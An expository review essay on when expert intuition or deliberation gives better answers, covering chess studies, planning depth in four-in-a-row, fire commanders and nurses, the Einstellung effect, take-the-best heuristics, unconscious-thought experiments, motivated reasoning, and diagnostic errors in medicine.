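If experts rely mainly on recognition, hurrying them should do little harm. Vidulich and Tsang review several studies that seemed to confirm this. In one from 1988, three masters played about as well in very fast games as in slower ones, while three weaker players played worse in the fast games. However, the chess expert who rated the moves could not tell the two groups apart in the slower games, even though the masters should have won nearly all of them. An expert who missed such a large difference could also have missed a decline in the masters' play.

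Another study found that results in five-minute tournaments accounted for 64 to 81 per cent of the variation in players' rankings from slower games. Its author concluded that players differ mostly in how well they think fast. But fast thinking can include some search, and a player who searches efficiently in a slow game may also do so with only a few seconds to think.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same result. When Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played several masters or grandmasters at once, he performed at a rating of 2646 instead of his usual 2750. Fernand Gobet and Simon thought this drop was small enough to support the view that experts rely on recognition. Critics pointed out that a rating of 2646 would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to about 60th.

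Other experimenters tried to disrupt search while leaving recognition intact, either by hurrying players or by making them count backwards as they chose a move. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that both methods hurt experts more than novices, which suggests that experts search more. But counting backwards may interfere with more than search.

Vidulich and Tsang also analysed 11 world championship matches, in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. Moves that took less than a minute were generally better than slower ones, probably because the champions moved quickly when the position was easy. In the last five moves before the deadline, this reversed, and the quick moves became much worse. Quick moves were also worse when players had five minutes or less left than when they had plenty of time. Players who run short of time may have had harder positions, but the pattern suggests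 that champions are good at recognising when they don't need to deliberate, and that their play suffers when they are forced to move quickly.

Players can still recognise a lot in a few seconds. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) showed 56 positions for five seconds each to 63 players, from candidate masters (rated 2000 to 2200) to some of the best in the world. The players judged on a seven-point scale which side was ahead and by how much. Skill accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in how far their judgements differed from a chess program's. Five seconds allows only a short search, so better players must have taken in more at a glance. But it is easier to judge at a glance who is ahead than to find the move that keeps the advantage.

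### Does the first move survive?

A more direct test is to compare the first move a player mentions with the one they finally choose. Moxley and colleagues did this in a 2012 study, which Vidulich and Tsang describe. Players thought aloud for up to five minutes about each position. The table shows how often the two moves were the same.

| Players | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
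| Stronger (average rating 2194) | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker (average rating 1836) | 50% | 25% |

Both groups' final moves were better than their first ones, especially in difficult positions. So the stronger players could often trust their first idea in easy positions, but in difficult ones they replaced it about as often as the weaker players did, and found better moves by doing so.

Chassy and colleagues point out that a player may study a position for a couple of minutes before naming any move. The first move in Moxley's study may therefore reflect deliberation as well as intuition, in which case comparing it with the final move understates how much deliberation contributed. Neither move was a good guide to players' skill. Chassy and colleagues note that the quality of the first move explained 7.8 per cent of the variation in skill, and the quality of the final move 15.2 per cent.

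The usefulness of the first idea also depends on the player and the position. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) reports that less skilled players had more trouble with tactical positions, which depend on short-term threats, than with strategic ones, especially under time pressure. In a replication by Raab with slightly weaker players, lower-rated players' first ideas were not clearly better than their later ones.

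### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

Chess is so complicated that no model accurately reproduces the steps by which a person chooses a move. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) therefore used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, too many for players to examine them all, but its rules are simple enough for a model to imitate how people play.

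The model first scores each position. It counts patterns that could lead to four in a row, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds the results. For example, three pieces in a line with a free square beside them might count for much more than two. The score is quick to calculate but only approximate, like a player's first impression.

The model then improves on this impression with a best-first search, which always extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. Suppose Black has two possible moves, scored 2.3 and 1.8. The model examines the first and finds three replies for White, which leave Black with 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would choose the reply that leaves 0.3, so the model lowers the first move's score to 0.3 and examines the second move next. Most of the search therefore goes into the most promising-looking lines, whereas some other searches examine every move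 to the same depth.

The model discards moves with low scores, which is called heuristic pruning. To allow for lapses of attention, it also leaves out some patterns at random before each search and plans without them. If it leaves out White's three in a row, searching further won't necessarily reveal the danger. Finally, random variation in the scores lets the model choose differently in the same position, as people do.

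In games between people, the model predicted 41 per cent of moves exactly, far more than chance. The squares it examined also tended to be the ones people looked at. This makes it more plausible that the model describes how people think and doesn't just match their choices.

Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth, the length of the best line of play in the model's tree, increased by about a quarter of a move per session, and they had fewer lapses. Their ratings rose by about 90 points between the first session and the last. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The weights people gave to different patterns did not become more accurate. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, planning depth, attention and the weights all improved, but the weights had been less accurate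 to start with.

The increase in search depth with skill is more certain than the depth itself. Using the model, the researchers estimated that people looked four to six moves ahead. This is more than players report, partly because the model often kept searching after its choice was effectively settled. When the researchers added a rule to stop the search sooner, the estimates were lower but still increased with skill.

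When people had 20 seconds per move instead of five, they planned further ahead but played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further.

These results support the view that experts search further, but they also suggest that recognition helps them do so. In a memory test, better players were especially good at rebuilding the patterns that the model used to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who recognise patterns faster can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead.

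It is less clear how far this applies to chess. Five sessions can improve someone's play at a new game, but a grandmaster has practised for many years. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes four-in-a-row as relatively simple, and van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect pattern knowledge to matter more in chess, where many important patterns are hard to discover. Kuperwajs and colleagues mention a compromise, in which novices become experts by searching deeper and then grandmasters through better recognition.

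### One option at a time

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how fire commanders make good decisions when they don't have time to compare every option. Most of the time, the commanders thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two.

Klein called this recognition-primed decision. A commander recognises the kind of fire and thinks of an action that usually suits it. They then mentally simulate carrying it out. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the plan, and if they can't fix the problem, they go on to the next most plausible option. For example, a commander might think of sending a crew up the main stairs, imagine the stairs collapsing before the crew can get back, and decide to use a ladder instead. Like Simon's homeowner, the commander takes the first option that is good enough, but experience makes it likely that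 a good option comes first.

The process therefore includes both intuition and deliberation. Vidulich and Tsang object that Klein attributes expertise mostly to intuition. In the difficult chess positions Moxley studied, strong players did better by replacing their first idea, although they had five minutes to think and, unlike firefighters, faced no emergency.

Much of the evidence for Klein's approach comes from interviews about real incidents, which can uncover knowledge that experts can't put into words. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature or sick newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first, the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in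 adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers used to train new nurses.

Interviews are much weaker evidence about how someone reached a decision. A commander who remembers considering only one option may have rejected others too quickly to notice, or forgotten them. As Wason and Evans found with the card puzzle, people can give sincere reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Researchers also can't use interviews to establish how often an expert's intuition is right, especially if they choose their experts by reputation, as is common in this field. To measure that, they need to record judgements before the outcome is known.

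### When can people trust an expert's intuition?

Klein and Kahneman had both spent much of their careers studying intuition, Klein where it worked and Kahneman where it failed. When they worked together to identify their disagreements, they found that they mostly agreed. Both accepted Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", and they agreed on two conditions for trusting it.

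First, the situation must provide regular cues to what will happen or what will work. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some warning. Public information about a company is a poor guide to how its share price will change, because the price already reflects what investors know. The cues don't have to be perfect. A good poker player loses many hands, but can still learn which bets pay off in the long run.

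Second, the person must have enough practice to learn the cues, with quick, clear feedback. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as confident about each new candidate.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

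People can feel confident in an intuition even when these conditions are not met. They feel sure when the information they have fits together, even if it is flimsy. They may also carry their confidence from a task they have mastered to one they haven't. An experienced auditor, for example, may be very good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by the situation and the person's experience of it rather than by how certain the person feels.

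Researchers can struggle to tell in advance whether a situation is regular enough. Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts found that experts did no better than newspaper readers at predicting events years ahead, which wasn't obvious beforehand. If researchers call a situation regular only because experts do well in it, the first condition can't explain why experts do well. Researchers have to show separately that the cues predict the outcomes, for example with a statistical model.

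Skilled intuition may still need checking even when both conditions are met. Chess meets both, and strong players still improve on the first move that comes to mind by thinking further.

### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Recognition can stop people from finding an answer they would otherwise see. This is called the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 by giving people five problems about measuring water with jugs, which they could all solve by the same method. Over 80 per cent then used that method on problems that had a much simpler solution. When they were given a problem the old method couldn't solve, 64 per cent failed to find the simple solution, compared with 5 per cent of people who hadn't practised the old method.

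These people had learned their habit in a few minutes. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested whether years of expertise would protect people from the effect or make it worse. They asked chess players to find the quickest win in a position with two solutions. One took five moves and was a smothered mate, a famous sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen so that the enemy king has no escape from a knight. The other took only three moves but was less familiar.

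Players who missed the shorter solution then saw the same position with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

| Players | Found the three-move win with the familiar one available | Found it without the familiar one |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
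| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (average rating 1895) | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B (average rating 1677) | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average rating 1506) | Not tested | 0% |

Every expert could find the three-move win when the familiar solution was removed. When it was present, the masters did about as well as Class B players did without it. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the familiar solution lowered experts' performance by about three standard deviations, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win a game. The estimate is rough because each group had only six to 11 players and, in the comparison between candidate masters and Class C players, neither group found the win. However, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, report differences of similar size with other problems.

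All the experts noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed to find it had started to deliberate, and they spent about eight or nine seconds looking, roughly as long as those who succeeded.

Their eye movements suggest why. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), candidate masters who had seen the smothered mate said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in that mate. They spent little time on the squares needed for the shorter win. Players who saw the version without the smothered mate divided their attention evenly at first, then moved to the squares needed for the win shortly before announcing the answer.

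Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the first idea directs attention towards whatever fits it, without the person noticing. The players were pruning other moves from their search without realising it. Eye movements can't fully establish the cause, since people may look at the old squares because they are still thinking about the old solution. Either way, the players were not examining the alternatives they said they were looking for.

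People are most likely to stick with their first idea when it is good enough to keep, because it gives them no reason to abandon it. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested experts and novices on positions where the familiar move was either good but not the best, or a blunder. When the move was good, players who chose it kept looking at it, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away from it. When it was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

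Experts also underestimate the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked how many players would find the shorter one. The experts predicted that 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters would find it. The actual figures were 18 per cent and zero.

The grandmasters saw the smothered mate first too, but typically found the shorter win about seven seconds later. Bilalić and colleagues think the grandmasters knew the less familiar pattern well enough for it to come to mind despite the smothered mate. If so, the remedy for being misled by one pattern is to know more patterns. But a three-move win is also short enough for a grandmaster to find by searching, and the experiment doesn't show whether they recognised it or searched for it.

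## When does thinking less give better answers?

Thinking less usually saves effort and loses some accuracy, but it could improve an answer in two ways. Using less information might make a prediction more accurate, and deliberating for less time might stop a person from spoiling a good first judgement. The two are easy to confuse, but how much information people use is separate from how long they deliberate. A doctor can spend an hour on a single test result or glance at 20 results in a minute.

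### One good reason

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that heuristics can be more accurate than methods that use all the available information. His best-known example is take-the-best, a heuristic for judging which of two things has more of some quality. A person compares the two on the most reliable cue. If the cue distinguishes them, the person chooses accordingly and ignores everything else. If it doesn't, they move to the next most reliable cue.

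Suppose someone wants to know which of two American cities has the higher rate of homelessness. The table shows four cities and three cues from *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008). The most reliable cue is on the left, and a "yes" suggests a higher rate.

| City | Rent control? | Few vacant homes? | Warm climate? | Homeless people per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
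| Los Angeles | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10,526 |
| Chicago | No | Yes | No | 6,618 |
| New York | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5,024 |
| New Orleans | No | No | Yes | 2,671 |

Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so a person comparing them moves on to vacant homes. Chicago has fewer, so they correctly choose Chicago. They never look at the climate, which would have favoured New Orleans. Someone who counted all three cues equally would have had a tie.

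Take-the-best wrongly picks New York over Chicago as the city with more homelessness, because New York has rent control and Chicago doesn't. The rent control cue has a validity of 0.90, which means that when only one of two cities has rent control, that city has more homelessness 90 per cent of the time.

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 sets of real data, including house prices, professors' salaries and school drop-out rates. They compared it mainly with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives each cue a weight and adds up the results. The weights are those that best fit the known cases, allowing for overlap between cues. The researchers also tested a rule that counts every cue equally.

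Each method learned from part of the data and was then tested on pairs from the rest. Guessing would be right half the time. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the average results.

| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases (fit) | Correct on new cases (prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

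Regression fit the cases used to build it better than any other method but was the worst at predicting new ones. Take-the-best predicted slightly better with less than a third of the cues. This is a less-is-more effect, in which a method that uses less information or computation is more accurate, even if using more would take no extra time or effort.

Take-the-best predicted only three percentage points better than regression, and some complex methods did better still. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that a Bayesian network that estimated how the cues depended on each other predicted up to three points better than take-the-best on the same data, but took days to compute.

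### Why a biased rule can predict better

Regression did worse on new cases because it had overfitted the old ones, treating accidents of the sample as if they were lasting patterns. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by dividing a method's expected error into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average prediction across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is unpredictable variation in the outcome, which no method can remove.

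Suppose the midday temperature in a town varies around a true average of 20 degrees. One forecaster estimates the average from a few recent readings, and so predicts 16 degrees half the time and 24 the other half. Another ignores the readings and always predicts 18. The table shows error as the square of the difference between the predicted and actual temperatures.

| Forecaster | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected error |
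|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the readings | 0 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Always predicts 18 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 13 |

The second forecaster is always slightly wrong about the average but still predicts better, because the first is often very wrong. With four times as many readings, the first forecaster's variance would fall to 4 and the two would predict equally well. With more readings than that, it would be a mistake to ignore them.

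Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with simulated temperatures over a year. The true pattern was a cubic curve, and each method learned from 30 noisy readings. A simpler quadratic curve predicted better than a tenth-degree curve, even though only the tenth-degree curve could match the true pattern.

Simple rules therefore do best when people have few or noisy observations to learn from. They also do well when cues are highly correlated. If cities with rent control nearly always have few vacant homes, someone who has looked at one cue learns little from the other.

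A simple rule can also do better when one cue outweighs the rest combined. Suppose three cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1. If the first favours Chicago, the other two can add up to only 3 for New York, so ignoring them never changes the choice. This is exact pruning. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the last two cues together can outweigh the first, so ignoring them is heuristic pruning. Only four of the 20 data sets had weights that fell steeply enough for exact pruning.

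Even then, a person has to learn the order of the cues from a limited sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton simulated a case where the weights fell steeply and the cues were unrelated. Take-the-best had no bias, but it had higher variance than a more elaborate version that allowed for dependencies between cues, and so predicted worse. A dominant cue therefore helps take-the-best but doesn't guarantee that it will predict best.

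Simple rules have also done well in business. Experienced retail managers often treat customers as inactive if they haven't bought anything for nine months. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a study in which this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a sophisticated statistical model. In another study, researchers tested 14 methods for finding the best investment portfolio. Each method had ten years of data to learn from, but none consistently earned better returns than dividing the money equally among the funds.

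These contests compare methods that use different amounts of information, so they don't show that intuition beats deliberation. Nobody does a multiple regression in their head, so regression is a poor stand-in for careful thought, and a person can apply take-the-best slowly and deliberately.

People seem able to learn when one cue is enough. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were given six cues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. Take-the-best gave the correct answer about 90 per cent of the time in one group, and adding up weighted cues was as accurate in the other. With feedback, people's choices came to agree with take-the-best more often in the first group and less often in the second.

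### Ignoring information or discounting it

The forecasters could also have used the readings without fully trusting them. Someone who started at 18 and moved a quarter of the way towards the readings would predict 17.5 or 19.5. These predictions have a squared bias of 2.25 and a variance of 1, so the expected error, including noise, is 12.25, lower than for either of the other two options.

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) argue against less-is-more effects by proving that a statistical method becomes take-the-best or equal weighting when its prior is infinitely strong. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data, and a stronger prior takes more data to change. If the prior is infinitely strong, no data can change the belief about whatever the heuristic ignores, which for take-the-best is the overlap between cues. With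 no prior, the same method becomes ordinary regression.

Parpart and colleagues then tried priors of many strengths on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every one. Regression had fitted accidental patterns too closely, but ignoring patterns in the data altogether also made predictions less accurate.

Sample size also affected how well the heuristics did against regression. In predicting house prices, take-the-best beat regression when both learned from 20 pairs of houses but lost when they learned from 100. In another simulation, the researchers specified in advance whether each cue pointed to a higher or lower value, for both regression and equal weighting. Regression then beat equal weighting, which suggests that it had previously lost partly because it got the direction of some cues wrong.

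Parpart and colleagues found the best strength for the prior by testing every strength on the new cases, whereas a person would have to choose one before knowing the answers. They also leave open whether people can carry out the better method. If it's too difficult, a heuristic may be the best practical substitute, but then people would be using it to save effort, as the older view supposed.

Someone with little data can predict better by ignoring some of it than by trusting all of it fully. But a method that gave the extra information less weight beat the heuristics in all 20 data sets. This contradicts Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that when ignoring information helps, people would gain nothing from complex strategies even if thinking took no time or effort.

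### Giving reasons

The second idea is that deliberation itself can do harm. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite experiments in which expert golfers, unlike novices, putted better when they had only three seconds than when they could take as long as they liked. The experts probably did worse with more time because they paid attention to a practised movement and so interfered with it. But a golf swing is very different from judging which of several options is best, so the result may not apply to such judgements.

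In the classic experiment, reported in *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate several brands of strawberry jam and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that had a correlation of only about 0.11 with the experts', compared with about 0.55 for students who had not given reasons.

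In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some gave reasons for their preferences and others evaluated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons may lead people to concentrate on things that are easy to describe, such as how chunky a jam is, and give them too much weight. Evaluating every feature, they suggest, instead leads people to find something good and bad about each option, so the options come to seem more alike.

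The first explanation draws on Nisbett and Wilson's argument in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. If so, someone who explains a preference may give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with it, as people did in Wason's card puzzle. The jam study suggests that people may then believe these reasons and change their preference to fit.

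Experts are a questionable standard for taste, however. A student who stops agreeing with them about jam may have discovered what they personally like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem by letting students pick a poster to take home and asking them a few weeks later how satisfied they were with it. Those who had given reasons before choosing were less satisfied. Wilson and colleagues assume that people often form satisfactory preferences when left to themselves, and that analysing reasons can disturb those preferences.

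This is evidence against one kind of deliberation in matters of taste, where people have to put a feeling into words. It doesn't apply in the same way to the price of a ball, which a person can check by subtraction.

### Letting the unconscious decide

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* quotes Benjamin Franklin's advice to make difficult decisions by listing the pros and cons over several days and seeing where the balance lies. In 2006, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues recommended nearly the opposite. They claimed that people choose better between complex options if they take in the information, then do something else for a while and let unconscious thought solve the problem. They theorized that unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought.

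In a typical experiment, people read 12 facts about each of four cars, such as whether the car has good mileage. One group thinks about the cars for a few minutes while the other does a puzzle, and then everyone chooses a car. The best car is the one with the most good features. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62 per cent of the distracted people chose the best option, compared with 31 per cent of those who had deliberated.

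These experiments had only 322 participants in total, and each person made a single choice, so a few additional careful readers in one group could change the result a lot. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 399 students in *On making the right choice* (2015). Supporters of the effect had argued that failed replications used the wrong conditions, so the researchers followed the supporters' recommendations in detail, including the use of a word-search puzzle as the distraction.

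Each student chose once after deliberating and once after the puzzle. They chose the best option 58 per cent of the time after deliberating and 62 per cent after the puzzle, a difference that was not statistically significant. Counting only each student's first choice, the figures were 55.6 and 55.2 per cent.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined the results of 61 comparisons, including their own. Forty-five showed no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and four favoured deliberation. On average, distraction had a small advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant results in its favour came from small studies. Journals may have been more willing to publish small studies when their results were surprising. After a correction for this possible bias, the advantage fell to 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14.

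The correction depends on the assumption that small studies would scatter evenly around the true effect if researchers published them all. That assumption may be wrong, but the large experiment doesn't rely on it and supports the same conclusion. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) also found no significant benefit for doctors and medical students making clinical decisions.

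Deliberation didn't help either. Students who could stop thinking whenever they liked took 23 seconds on average, and did about as well as those who had to wait three minutes. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds while reading about the cars. On this account, the distracted students then remembered their preference, while the others spent their time looking for reasons to support theirs. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

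### Defending the first answer

Rationalisation means looking for reasons to keep an answer one already has. It explains how someone can deliberate for a long time without improving their answer. In De Neys's model, for example, a person can stop deliberating because they have found enough support for a lure.

People in Bago and De Neys's two-response experiments rarely abandoned a right first answer, so rationalisation seldom seems to turn right answers into wrong ones on reasoning problems. Deliberation may do more harm in motivated reasoning, where people want a particular answer to be true.

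In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found more faults in the study it disagreed with, and people said afterwards that they held their original view more strongly.

But people can be more sceptical of unwelcome evidence than of welcome evidence without engaging in motivated reasoning. Someone whose thermometer shows water boiling at 50 degrees should suspect the thermometer. Likewise, someone with good grounds for a belief is right to suspect a study that contradicts it. To show that people are reasoning from loyalty or desire, researchers have to separate what people want to be true from what they already believe.

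### Are reflective people more partisan?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people who reason well can be more partisan, because they are better at defending their side. For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and colleagues showed Americans the results of an imaginary test of a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
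| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75 per cent got better, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't use it. The tempting wrong answer is that the cream works, because far more people in total got better with it than without it. People who were good with numbers were more likely to avoid this mistake.

Other participants were told that the same numbers showed how a ban on carrying concealed handguns affected crime. Numerate people now did much better when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't, and this gap was larger than among less numerate people. Kahan argues that people accept a quick answer if they like it and work through the numbers if they don't. Distrusting the quick answer only helps people who can do the calculation, so they can correct the errors they dislike while keeping the ones they like.

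Kahan had reported a similar pattern for the Cognitive Reflection Test in 2013. People judged whether the test was a good measure of open-mindedness after hearing which side of the climate debate supposedly scored higher on it. Those who did well on the test themselves were more influenced by whether the claimed result favored their own side.

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand disagree that people use their reasoning ability to defend their political side. If people did this, those who reason better should be more likely to believe false headlines that favour their own party. In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), Pennycook and Rand asked people to judge true and false news headlines. People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling them apart, even when a headline favoured their own party.

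That study compares different people, who may differ in ways other than how much they reflect. Bago, Rand and Pennycook therefore used the two-response method in *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020). After thinking again without a time limit or memory task, people believed fewer false headlines, whether or not the headlines fit their politics.

The two sides used very different materials. Many false headlines are implausible to anyone who stops to think, so reflection can correct an obvious error. When people read a table about gun control, they can accept or resist its conclusion on a question they have argued about before. Reflection could therefore reduce belief in fake news and still increase disagreement about contested evidence.

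Ben Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tested this second possibility in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021). They used a task like Kahan's but also measured what people already believed about the facts. Political identity still affected how people judged the evidence, but no more among better reasoners than among others. Better reasoners did rely more on their existing beliefs. Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) looked for Kahan's original pattern in a large, nationally representative US sample and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

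The evidence now favours Pennycook and Rand's view that reflection doesn't make people more loyal to their party. Kahan could still be right that skilled reasoners disagree more over evidence, because people with different beliefs will move further apart if they are better at judging new evidence by those beliefs. Whether that is a fault depends on how well founded their initial beliefs were.

### What people believe about deliberation

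Most people seem to trust deliberation more than intuition, although popular books and famous inventors often praise intuition. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning*, described imaginary people who tackled complex problems either by following their intuition or by reflecting deeply. Some descriptions also mentioned how accurate the person's answers were. Participants rated each person's reasoning ability and intelligence, and said whether they would follow that person's advice.

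People rated deliberators higher than intuitive reasoners at every level of accuracy. This was true of English speakers from several countries, French people and Indians, and two versions of ChatGPT gave similar ratings. The preference was strongest when the description didn't mention accuracy, presumably because people assumed that deliberators were right more often. But it remained when the researchers described both as 95 per cent accurate.

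People also showed this preference in a study where they could win a pound by betting on someone who would solve a reasoning problem. About 77 per cent bet on the accurate deliberator and 22 per cent on the accurate intuitive reasoner. Participants were told only that both were very accurate, so they may still have suspected that the deliberator was a little better.

The preference didn't require much deliberation. It appeared even when people had about six seconds to respond, and when they also had to remember a pattern of crosses. People seem to have an intuition that deliberation is better.

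When judging strangers, it is often sensible to favor the person who thinks longer, since someone who has thought carefully can usually explain their answer and has had a chance to catch mistakes. This preference is harder to justify when we know two people are equally accurate, because the one who needs less time and effort has the more efficient method.

People also gave credit for deliberation that didn't improve accuracy. Participants rated a reasoner who reflected deeply above one who answered quickly, even when both were right only 5 per cent of the time.

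## When does stopping early cause errors at work, and what helps?

Doctors often think of a diagnosis within minutes of meeting a patient. This can lead to premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis before checking the alternatives. For example, a doctor might see a man with chest pain after a heavy meal, decide that it is indigestion and never order the test that would reveal a heart attack. Medicine is a good place to study how stopping early causes errors at work, because researchers have both records of real errors and experiments on how doctors think.

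### What the error records show

Diagnostic errors are common, though estimates depend on what researchers count as an error. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, published in 2026, found errors in 15 per cent of adult inpatients, and 83 per cent of those patients were harmed. An American study with similar methods found errors in 7 per cent, perhaps because it used a narrower definition of error.

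The best-known evidence on causes comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), in which Mark Graber and colleagues collected 100 diagnostic errors from autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors injured patients, 33 of whom died. The researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the doctors where possible, and listed everything that seemed to have contributed to the errors.

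Seven of the 100 cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the researchers identified 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Faults in the doctor's thinking or perception contributed to 74 of the 100 errors, and organisational faults, such as poor communication, contributed to 65. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while a lack of knowledge was uncommon.

*Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, a study of malpractice claims, reports a different result for gaps in knowledge. Reviewers found such gaps in 48 per cent of 181 errors and failures of judgement in 79 per cent. The two studies drew on different kinds of cases, and reviewers may also classify the same mistake differently. If a doctor never considered a blood clot in the lung, one reviewer could call that premature closure and another could call it a failure to learn how such clots present.

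### Judging a mistake in hindsight

Reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong may be more likely to find fault with the doctor's reasoning. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians, all members of a society for improving diagnosis, to look for biases in eight written cases. Each case had two equally likely diagnoses. The physicians identified twice as many biases when the outcome implied that the doctor in the case had been wrong, although the doctor's reasoning was the same. They also disagreed about which biases were present, despite their special interest in the subject.

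A collection of errors also doesn't show how often doctors do the same thing and are right, and hiding the outcome wouldn't solve that problem. Suppose doctors accept their first diagnosis without checking in 800 of 1,000 cases, and are wrong 10 per cent of the time whether they check or not. They will make 80 errors without checking and 20 after checking. Someone who studies only the errors will find premature closure in 80 per cent of them, even though checking made no difference.

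Laura Zwaan and colleagues partly avoided this in a 2012 study by reviewing the records of successive patients with breathing problems, whether or not their doctors had made an error. They found signs that insufficient knowledge contributed to poor decisions, but no evidence that biases had caused the errors.

### Stopping too soon or not knowing enough?

The psychologist Geoffrey Norman and his colleagues argued in 2017 that missing knowledge causes more diagnostic errors than bias does. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, also treats knowledge as central to diagnostic skill. On this view, intuition draws mostly on experience with earlier patients and deliberation draws mostly on formal medical knowledge, so a doctor who lacks the relevant knowledge can go wrong with either.

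Quick diagnoses are often accurate. In a 1988 study, primary care doctors had the right diagnosis from the patient's main complaint alone in 78 per cent of cases. In 2012, Sherbino and colleagues found that doctors spent less time on the cases they diagnosed correctly. But people tend to be quick when a case is easy, as chess champions are with easy positions, so these findings don't show that slowing down is useless.

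For beginners, however, taking more time can go with greater accuracy. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback*, a 2026 study of medical students, found that those who reached the correct diagnosis had spent more time on the patient's history and examination but ordered fewer tests, so they were not more thorough about everything.

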